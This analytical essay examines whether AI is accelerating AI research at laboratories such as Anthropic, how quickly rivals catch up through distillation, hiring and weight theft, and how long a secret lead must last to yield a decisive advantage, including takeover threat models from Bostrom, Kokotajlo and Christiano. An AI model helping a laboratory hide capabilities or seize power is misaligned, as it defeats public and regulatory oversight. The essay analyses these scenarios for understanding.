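A high score doesn't show how much of a laboratory's work AI does. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index that measures this for its own research. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, the index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. It worked at AL3 or above in more than 90 percent of that research and development, and it did not reach AL5 in any area.

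According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company concedes that no standard method exists and that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The jump from 1 to 26 percent may also exaggerate the underlying change, because a modest improvement could have moved many tasks from "collaborates" to "leads" if most were already close to the line. The index also measures only who does the work, so it would still be 26 percent if Claude took as long to do its share as people used to.

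In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is similarly limited because it describes the length of task the system can manage, not how much faster OpenAI's research has become. The company's next target, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher.

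Surveys that ask staff about speed give by far the highest figures. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure staff gave for an earlier model a few months before. Both figures come from informal Slack polls. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

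A twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a much smaller gain for the company. By Amdahl's law, if AI made 55 percent of the necessary work 12 times as fast and did not speed up the rest, research as a whole would go only twice as fast.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took about two and a half full-time staff, and METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

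METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's models had gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

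METR was confident that the current acceleration was not caused by faster growth in training compute, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, so m is about 2 ÷ 1.2, or 1.7. At the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3, m is about 1.2 and 2.1. These values are a little low if AI was already helping before October 2025, because the calculation uses that period as its baseline.

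This also helps to reconcile METR's finding with Anthropic's own. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the model's technical report) found no sustained doubling of pace due to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), by the blogger thezvi, gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Both findings can hold if the pace has doubled overall and AI is responsible for most, but not all, of the increase. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

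The factor of two is uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that the index might overstate real improvement and that growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggested that the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

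Outsiders cannot settle these doubts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

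### The view from outside

The public record shows much less acceleration. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score on its capabilities index had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no clear change of pace. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If AI research were compounding strongly across the industry, we would expect Epoch's index to rise faster over time.

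Part of the discrepancy comes from which models people can see. According to thezvi, someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7, and METR's estimate rose to 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR also compared the company's public risk report from August with a private version and, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, concluded that the public one understated the acceleration at the time.

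The indexes also measure different things. Epoch's trend follows the best model from any company, so one company could speed up for some time before the trend changed, especially if it started behind. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers falls between the two pictures and may be the better guide to the whole industry.

### A faster pace or an accelerating one

METR's estimate compares the average pace of progress before October 2025 with the average pace after it, so it cannot show whether progress is still speeding up. Suppose two laboratories start at the same pace. One's pace doubles immediately and then stays constant, while the other's rises steadily until it has tripled after a year. In that first year, both make as much progress as they would have made in two years at the old pace. In the second year, the first laboratory again makes two years' worth of progress, while the other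 makes four years' worth if its pace keeps rising by the same amount each year.

Some signs suggest that the pace at Anthropic is still climbing. METR believed that factors other than AI played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025 and that AI's contribution had grown since. The estimate rose from 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added the newest models, but that increase is well within the margin of error. METR also saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, chips or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the review and was not confident in that conclusion.

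Based on the report, thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The researcher Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's automation index and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be near full automation of it by the end of that year. Both extrapolations rest on the doubtful assumption that the remaining work will be about as easy to automate as the work AI has already taken over. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and METR concluded, according to McCandlish's summary, that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

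Even if the pace kept rising through 2027, that would be weak evidence about r. AI is taking over a growing share of the work, which raises the pace for as long as the share can grow, whether r is 0.5 or 2. The stock of chips is also growing, whereas r in Davidson and Houlden's model describes what happens once people no longer take part in the research and the stock of chips is fixed. Measurements from a laboratory that is partway through automating its research can show that m is above 1, and METR's probably do for Anthropic. Estimating r from them would require separating the gains due to better software from those due to extra chips and newly automated tasks. Much of the data that might allow this is in the part of METR's report that Anthropic redacted.

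## How AI rivals catch up, and whether concealment stops them

Even if AI has doubled the pace of research at one laboratory, premise 4 holds only if that speedup extends the laboratory's lead faster than leaks and imitation shrink it. Rivals today are usually less than a year behind the leading AI companies. But much of what they copy is sold publicly, so that gap doesn't directly show how fast they would catch up with a laboratory that released nothing.

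### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements compare closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI's four-month lag is an average over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because scores on the index are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. This test is generous, and the lag rose to six months when Epoch required a strictly higher score.

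The gap in points suggests a slightly longer lag. The best score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by 14 points a year, so the average gap of 8 points equals about seven months of progress.

Open models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that this estimate may be too high, because people who run private tests often rent open models from outside hosting companies, which may run them badly.

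The most detailed figures for hacking are in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in July 2026. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on these as the best closed models of four months earlier. The institute also had models attack simulated company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. There GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

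The narrowing may not last. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI's results don't show how long open models will take to match them. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on a different set of cyber tests.

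Chinese developers, who make most of the leading open models, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months, according to Epoch AI. The US standards institute NIST put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026, Inc. Russia reports.

The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), by contrast, reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which the best Chinese model was only 3 percent behind the best American one on the LiveBench test, compared with 15 percent earlier in the year. But a gap in scores doesn't translate directly into months. If the best models all score a little above 80, half a year of progress may be worth only two or three points. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export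 controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

Leads among the top companies are shorter. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, in The Decoder, reports Epoch's finding that the top place on its index changed hands 17 times after February 2024, when GPT-4 lost it. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, and the longest since GPT-4's, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Sometimes a company overtook its own model. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts only 12 changes from one company to another since March 2023, so a typical company probably leads for longer than a typical model.

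### How reasoning models spread

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem in a long series of written steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI hid the full chains of thought from customers so that competitors couldn't train on them.

DeepSeek released R1, its own reasoning model, four months later, in January 2025. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model, though it had not fully caught up. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) reran old models on tests from the period and found that R1 was 12 points behind on a scale where the best model of that period scores 100. An updated version closed the original gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. As with the hydrogen bomb,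 the catch-up time depends on whether catching up means building a similar kind of model, which took four months, or an equally good one, which took about twice as long.

Cloutier and colleagues think open models catch up in half the time with each new era of AI. Open models took until July 2024 to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was on the market by mid-2023. In the current era of AI agents, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2. However, the trend is based on three eras, and the analysts chose the models and tests themselves. Six months is also well over half of the previous era's eight and a half.

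Followers also use less computation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training R1 took about a tenth as much as training o1, though the o1 figure is very rough. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) cites an Epoch estimate that the price of using a model of a given ability falls by a factor of about 50 a year. If the cost of training a model to a known level fell just as fast, a company with a tenth of the leader's budget could afford to match the leader's model about seven months later. Seven months is also the average Chinese lag, but the agreement may be a coincidence because training and use are different costs.

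It is hard to say how much the followers learned from o1 itself, because by mid-2024 every major laboratory was already publishing research on letting models compute for longer before they answer. Epoch AI raises the possibility of a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's success convinces the others that something can be done, and they then put much more effort into it. The dates fit that explanation, but they also fit the possibility that several laboratories were about to succeed anyway.

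All these lags are measured from the date the leader released its model. R1 came out only a month after the full version of o1, but Kokotajlo and colleagues think OpenAI probably had a model as good as R1 some months before it launched o1. GPT-4 had finished training seven months before its release. If the leader never released a model, there would be no date to measure from. The measured lags are therefore evidence of how fast rivals copy something they can use and test, but they provide little evidence about a secret lead.

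### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation is the cheapest way to copy a commercially available model. A rival sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. DeepSeek distilled its own R1 model by training smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on R1's outputs.

| Model | Active size (parameters) | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
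|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The larger copies kept most of R1's ability on these tests. About 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text) are enough to distil R1 this way, according to Epoch AI.

In 2025, OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. In 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. MiniMax may have obtained as many as 100 billion tokens, 25 times the amount needed for DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accused, so their statements alone aren't enough to establish how much those companies gained.

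Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower get close to the leader's general ability with several times less computation, though probably not ten times less. Distilled models tend to be weaker at recalling facts and at tasks outside the popular tests. A follower also can't get all of its model's reasoning ability this way, since it still has to train the model by trial and error on a wide range of tasks.

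Secrecy stops distillation completely, because nobody can distil a model they can't query. A company can get part of the benefit by selling only its weaker models. At the index's recent rate of progress, if it held back each new model for six months, rivals could distil only a model about 7 points below its best. According to Epoch's essay, distillation is the most convincing explanation of how laboratories with few chips keep up. If that is right, a leader that stopped selling access to its models would take away its followers' most useful means of keeping up.

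### Using the leader's model to build the next one

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that AI that improves itself could make the American lead over China permanent. But a leader that sells access to its models could help rivals catch up. Suppose the leader's second model builds its third, and the third builds the fourth. If the leader then sells access to the fourth, a fast follower can use it to build a fifth without paying to develop the earlier ones, and may even end up in front.

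To get ahead, the follower would have to start work on the fifth model about as early as the leader. But the leader has the fourth model first, usually some months before customers do, and knows how it was made. So with equal chips, the argument shows that a follower can nearly catch up for much less money. It could overtake the leader only if it then moved faster, for example because it had more chips or spent less time on safety testing.

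The follower also has to be allowed to use the model. The leader could keep its best general model in-house and sell weaker ones, or models that are good at only one kind of work. Or it could sell only the things its AI makes, such as software or drugs. Automated research probably takes a great deal of computation, so a limit on how much each customer can buy would hurt a rival laboratory more than an ordinary business. The leader could also forbid customers to use its model for AI research, but it isn't clear how it would enforce this, since a rival could buy through intermediaries or disguise the work as ordinary programming.

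Whether self-improvement protects the lead depends a good deal on what the leader sells. If it keeps its best model in-house, followers can't use that model to speed up their own research, which answers most of the fast-follower argument. But the protection also depends on what other companies sell. If the second-best laboratory sells a model that is nearly as good, followers can use that one instead and lose very little. The leader gains only the margin between its hidden model and the best one on sale. Judging by the record of released models, another company would often close that margin within a few months.

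### People, papers and parallel discovery

Researchers who change jobs take methods with them, and the flow between the United States and China mostly favours the United States. Of every 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Leading Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments. Epoch AI finds a smaller pay gap for junior researchers, who earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs.

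Prominent exceptions include Yao Shunyu, who returned from the United States and became Tencent's chief AI scientist. Qian warns against treating a few such cases as a brain drain. This seems right for ordinary know-how, since one person knows only part of what a large laboratory does. But a single departing employee could end the concealment period by disclosing that the laboratory has automated its research, even without revealing any methods.

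American companies also hire from each other, without the barriers of pay and distance that Chinese companies face. A laboratory can limit how much departing staff reveal by sharing useful ideas with only a small group, but then the rest of its staff can't use them.

Published research helps both the leader and its rivals. The leading companies still read the academic literature, and they can copy techniques from DeepSeek and other open developers. A laboratory that stops publishing keeps its own ideas from rivals, but they can still use what others publish.

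Rivals can sometimes catch up using only the published literature and a demonstration that a method works. In 2020 DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, with limited public information. The team knew that the method worked, whereas rivals of a secret leader would not. The mathematicians who rediscovered GCHQ's public-key encryption also lacked that knowledge, and they took less than three and a half years. The AI field today is far larger than academic cryptography was in the 1970s, and several laboratories are working on automated research at the same time. Rediscovery should therefore be faster, though nobody has measured this.

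Newcomers can advance quickly when training methods are public. Nathan Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), says many Chinese companies needed only about six months to get close to the best open models, and some had started building large models only after DeepSeek's success. They could download the models they were chasing and read how DeepSeek had trained them, so they would presumably have taken longer if the method had been secret.

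### Stolen weights in *AI 2027*

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a thief can copy them even if the developer never releases the model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal their key algorithms. He thought China might also steal the weights of an automated researcher and start its own intelligence explosion. If it then took fewer precautions, it could overtake the laboratory it stole from.

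*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by forecasters, follows such a theft month by month. In mid-2026 a Chinese company called DeepCent is about six months behind an American one called OpenBrain. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. Chinese intelligence therefore has to choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one.

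AI 2027 describes a scenario in which a company, OpenBrain, hides an AI model from the public but not from its main rival, China. In January 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its research on algorithms. The company doesn't release it, and only about 250 people know its full abilities, but some of them are Chinese spies. In February, China copies the weights. A monitoring system detects the unusual transfer too late to prevent the theft.

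The scenario gives enough numbers to estimate roughly how long the reset lasts. An ordinary month here means the amount of progress OpenBrain would make in a month without AI. DeepCent needs about a month to get Agent-2 running efficiently. In that time OpenBrain moves 3 ordinary months ahead, because it is working at three times the normal pace. From March, a newer model raises OpenBrain's pace to four times normal.

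DeepCent now has the model that had tripled OpenBrain's pace, but half as many chips as OpenBrain. If half the chips mean half the pace, DeepCent makes 1.5 ordinary months of progress each month. It is 3 ordinary months behind, which would take it two months to cover at that pace, compared with six before the theft. But OpenBrain gains 2.5 ordinary months on it every month. After about two and a half months, the gap is 9 ordinary months, and DeepCent is six months behind again. If its pace falls only with the square root of its chips, it takes about five months to fall six months behind again.

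This calculation ignores any improvements DeepCent makes to its stolen model, so the real recovery would be slower. The scenario's multipliers are also guesses. Still, the calculation shows how a lead erased by theft can reopen, depending on how fast each side progresses with the same model.

### Would AI speed up theft too?

If AI makes hacking easier than defence, leaks could speed up along with research, contrary to the assumption that the leak rate stays constant while the leader accelerates. There is some evidence that this could happen. According to the October report that Epoch lists under its work on open-weight models, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Any intelligence service can download that model and run it without its developer knowing.

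However, a leader can defend itself with better models than a thief can use to attack it. On the cyber tests above, the best open models are four to seven months behind, and a leader that hides its newest model has defensive tools its rivals have never seen. AISI ran its simulated attacks on networks without active defenders, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded laboratory.

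Theft of weights also differs from the steady leak in the earlier formula because it happens rarely and takes everything at once. Suppose a rival steals the leader's model once every two years and makes little progress of its own. If the leader's research becomes four times as fast, the rival gains four times as much progress from each theft without getting better at stealing, but it is also four times as far behind just before each theft. To fall no further behind than before, it would have to steal four times as often, from a leader that becomes more careful after every theft it detects.

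Security measures can slow the leader's own research. In the scenario, the simplest defence would be to cut the fast data links between OpenBrain's data centres and the outside. OpenBrain needs some of those links to move weights between sites during training, so it keeps them and adds encryption and monitoring. Even a failed theft could slow a leader down if the leader responded with stricter rules. AI will probably increase the rate of theft somewhat, but the evidence so far doesn't suggest that theft will increase as fast as the pace of research might.

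### Chips after a leak

A rival that has a stolen model or a leaked method still needs chips to use it. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI. AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, so a rival with a tenth as much can test far fewer ideas. Even a follower that fully understood a new method on the day it was released would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

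Despite this disadvantage, Chinese developers have reached the leader's old level within months, because a level that has already been achieved gets cheaper to reach. But the disadvantage may well have kept them from overtaking the leader. Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 is American.

Aschenbrenner thought chips would not hold China back for long. He considered the chips China could already make good enough, and he expected electricity to become the main limit on the largest training projects. China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. Qian, writing more than two years later, finds that advanced chips and memory are still the main limit, and that extra electricity can't replace them. The later evidence favours Qian for now. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years but is less sure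 about the longer run, since China may build better chips, smuggle them or rent them abroad. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening".

Automation should make chips matter more. A company with few chips can partly compensate with talented staff when people do the research, but when AI does it, the chips also determine how many researchers the company has. If a rival with a tenth of the leader's chips stole its model, the rival could run about a tenth as many copies and would have a tenth of the computing power for their experiments. Epoch AI notes that this could widen the gap in capability even if the ratio of chips stayed the same.

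Premise 4 is therefore fairly plausible for an American leader and a Chinese rival with far fewer chips. Secrecy would end distillation, and the rival's shortage of chips would limit how much it could do with anything it stole. The premise is much weaker for American companies with similar numbers of chips. A company that was behind could catch up by hiring a few well-informed people and completing a training run, or by making the same discovery itself.

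## How long a secret lead must last to matter

A laboratory that keeps rivals from copying it still gains little if its secret comes out too soon. Under Premise 5, a shorter secret suffices when AI automates AI research, but how short depends on what the leader wants. It may want a capability gap too large for rivals to resist. It may only need time for one action, such as testing a dangerous system or breaking into a rival's networks, before a rival that discovers the lead can catch up. Or it may want to finish something before regulators and the public can react. Three months of secrecy could be long enough to act before a legislature responds, but far too short to win a war.

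### What a month of secrecy adds

Suppose two laboratories start level and one secretly speeds up its research m times. After D months, the leader has made as much progress as the follower would make in m × D months, while the follower has made D months' worth. The follower-pace lead has therefore grown by

(m − 1) × D months

To add a year to its lead, a laboratory working at 1.5 times the normal pace has to keep its secret for 24 months. At twice the pace it needs 12 months, at five times 3 months and at ten times about 1.3 months. According to the METR figures, AI multiplies Anthropic's pace by about 1.7, which implies 17 months. These calculations assume that nothing leaks and that the speed-up stays constant. If it builds gradually, the calculation should use its average over the period.

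A secret is also easier to keep for a short time. If it has a 10 percent chance of coming out each month, it has an 8 percent chance of lasting 24 months, 28 percent of lasting 12, and 73 percent of lasting 3. This is probably the best argument for premise 5. It requires m to be large, but it doesn't require research to keep accelerating.

A rival usually needs less than a year to cover a lead equal to a year of progress at its old pace, because a rival that learns of the speed-up will try to automate too. If it immediately matches the leader's pace, which is m times its old one, it covers those 12 months of progress in 12 ÷ m months. The last column of the table assumes that it first spends three months at its old pace, about the length of a training run.

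| Speed-up (m) | Secrecy needed for a 12-month follower-pace lead | Clock-time lead if the rival matches the pace at once | Clock-time lead if the rival needs three months first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 24 months | 8 months | 9 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 6 months | 7.5 months |
| 5 | 3 months | 2.4 months | 4.8 months |
| 10 | 1.3 months | 1.2 months | 3.9 months |

If a rival matches the leader's pace as soon as the secret ends, the leader gains less time than it kept the secret for. The gain is D × (1 − 1/m), where D is how long the secret lasted and m is how many times faster the leader worked because of it. A year of secrecy adds six months to the lead at twice the pace and just under eleven months at ten times the pace, although the lead measured at the rival's old pace is nine times as large in the second case. Any lead from before the secret also shrinks. If both sides work five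 times as fast, a four-month lead becomes 24 days.

The leader could do worse than this if the rival automates with better tools than the leader had, or it could do better if the rival has too few chips to match the leader's pace.

A developer could use the extra time for safety work. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* gives the example of a system that needs six months of work on its controls after it is otherwise finished. In a close race, a developer that stopped to do this might lose the lead to a less careful one. To gain six months over a rival that matches its pace as soon as the secrecy ends, the developer would need 12 months of secrecy at twice the rival's pace, or almost 7 months at ten times. If the rival needed three months to automate, those figures would fall to 9 months and just under 4.

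### Bostrom on takeoffs and the gaps between projects

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom compares how long an AI takeoff might last with the usual gap between competing projects. A takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days, according to *Superintelligence 6*, from an online reading group on the book. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) reports that in his historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next.

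If a takeoff lasts days, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts. If it lasts decades, a follower one year behind will be in takeoff at the same time as the leader for most of it. A takeoff of months or years is about as long as the usual gap between projects, so either outcome is possible. Bostrom adds that even a project that starts its takeoff before the leader finishes could be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence, because progress would be accelerating, which is also why the gap between identical developers widens.

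Leads in AI are now at the short end of Bostrom's range or below it. The median model at the top of Epoch AI's index stayed there for about seven weeks, so a typical leader could finish a takeoff alone only if it took less than two months. A single large training run takes longer than that. A secret lead could be longer than these public ones, but the laboratory would need to build it up before the takeoff began.

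Bostrom also argues that a rival closely monitoring the leader might still need months to change its approach. A member of the reading group asked why a rival with access to the leader's code couldn't simply run it. Another replied that the code might be written for different computers, and that a team might take a while to accept that its own technology wouldn't win. Incompatible computers seem less of a problem now that rivals use similar chips, but a team could take longer to accept that its technology wouldn't win if the leader had hidden how well its own approach worked.

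### Does a faster world need a smaller lead?

Kokotajlo conjectures that the 30-year lead needed for a decisive advantage in the industrial era would shrink to 0.3 to 3 years if progress were 10 to 100 times faster. If so, a fairly short period of secrecy could be enough to gain a decisive lead. The duration formula gives similar figures if only the leader speeds up. At ten times the followers' pace, the leader would gain a 30-year lead, measured at the followers' pace, in 40 months. It would take under four months at a hundred times the pace, and 30 years at twice the pace.

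Kokotajlo's 2019 scenario seems to contain an arithmetic slip. The leader's advantage shrinks to six months partway through the transition, which he equates with a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era, but multiplying six months by 10 and by 100 gives 5 to 50 years. By his own standard of 30 years, six months would be enough only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

The conjecture also depends on whether a 30-year lead was enough. Kokotajlo claimed that on several occasions in the last 300 years, one country could have taken over the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. He expressed the advantage in chess ratings, where a player rated 400 points higher wins about 90 percent of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. His evidence included colonial conquests by small, advanced countries and a series of warships,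 each of which could defeat all the older ones together.

The naval evidence is weaker than he suggests. His list includes the *Dreadnought*, which had the firepower of only two or three older battleships. Colonial conquest is also hard to attribute to technology alone. Participants in the reading group on Bostrom's chapter pointed out that disease and large numbers of local allies helped the Spanish in the Americas. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find human allies too. That may be right, but then the size of the technological lead is a weaker predictor of who would win.

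A reader of the 2019 essay objected that a German army sent back from 1939 to 1910 would lose its supply base. Germany in 1939 lacked the reserves of fuel and munitions to complete such a conquest and relied on trade, including with the Soviet Union. The industry of 1910 couldn't have supplied enough fuel and steel, so the tanks would have run out of fuel. Kokotajlo thought that the Germans could take western Europe first and use its resources and industry or, failing that, reorient their own economy within a year or two and conquer the world afterwards. When the reader repeated that the Germans would run out of supplies before taking western Europe, Kokotajlo conceded that the reader might be right and said he was no historian.

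The objection is partly unfair, because a country that had pulled 30 years ahead would have built the factories it needed along the way. But it applies fairly well to an AI laboratory with a secret lead in software, which would have advanced designs and only today's factories to build them.

Another of the reader's examples is the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. The defenders' heavy weapons were mostly left over from the war against the Soviet Union, which ended in 1989, and the reader treated this as a technology gap of nearly 30 years. The United States quickly defeated the government, but the war ended in political failure. Even a military lead that large doesn't guarantee lasting control of a single country.

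In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew his conclusion but still stood by the 30-year premise. The historical cases suggest that a lead of decades can be overwhelming in battle, but they give little support to the exact figure of 30 years, and none to the idea that the required lead shrinks in strict proportion as progress speeds up. If industry and politics speed up less than research does, the required lead should shrink less than proportionally.

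### When a small project could pull ahead

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that a small group could gain a decisive advantage unless AI improved very abruptly. In a guest contribution to *Superintelligence 7*, he points out that a small group usually does research more slowly than the rest of the world, even if it starts with better technology. It also tends to sell or lease its technology, because the technology is worth more when more people use it. In wartime, countries share technology within their alliances until only a handful of competing factions remain.

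He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need about a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. That would give it the output of a $10 trillion economy, which he noted was still a modest fraction of the world total. With a 1,000-fold increase, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. AI companies have become much larger since 2014, and by the same arithmetic a company that spends $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold increase. The increase has to be in everything the company produces, so a hundredfold speed-up in AI research alone wouldn't be enough.

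A member of the reading group objected that a project wouldn't need to outproduce the world if it could defeat the main armies or steal what others made. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to productive work than to war, and that a very successful firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to take everyone else's.

He allowed for one exception. If AI research suddenly became the most important resource in the world, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent, but only if other people were unprepared for the change. He thought this unlikely, and even less likely if people communicated clearly. Secrecy would make clear communication harder, so hiding a lead could matter most in this case.

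Money is another obstacle. Christiano argued, in response to Kokotajlo, that a firm that refuses to sell its technology earns less revenue and falls behind in computing power. Kokotajlo answered that investors and parent companies can support a laboratory for years, as Google's parent company did when DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year. But he accepted that this would be harder in a fast-growing economy, where investors who could afford a leading project one year might be far too poor to fund it the next. A government could avoid the problem by taxing companies that use public AI and spending the money on a secret project.

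Christiano found it easier to imagine a major power winning. He agreed that one could pull ahead of the others and "eventually be able to win a war handily", and that this would take less time as progress sped up. Kokotajlo replied that he was picturing a company that used AI for lobbying and activism until it controlled the government, not one at war with the United States. Such a company would need less physical capacity and money than Christiano's argument assumes, but it would still need time to change people's minds.

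### From better software to factories and weapons

The leader can use better software immediately in a cyberattack, but most other uses require building something. *Trajectories to 2036* argues that a country with human-level AI would still have to turn it into material strength, which depends on raw materials, territory and industrial production. Research findings alone may not be worth much, especially if the country can no longer rely on global trade to manufacture things.

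In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano guessed that the four-year American lead in atomic bombs was a decisive advantage and that a two-year lead would not have been. Some readers doubted that four years was enough, because the United States had so few bombs and Soviet fighters might have shot down the slow aircraft carrying them. One thought the advantage would have become decisive after about ten years, and added that nobody knew at the time that the lead would last four. A leader that overestimates its lead may wait too long to use it.

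Another reader thought the comparison misleading because copying software is trivial, whereas the United States took years to mass-produce bombs. A laboratory can indeed run a new AI model on all its chips within days, but building what the model designs can take longer. A new chip factory still takes years, although automated research might find faster ways to build one.

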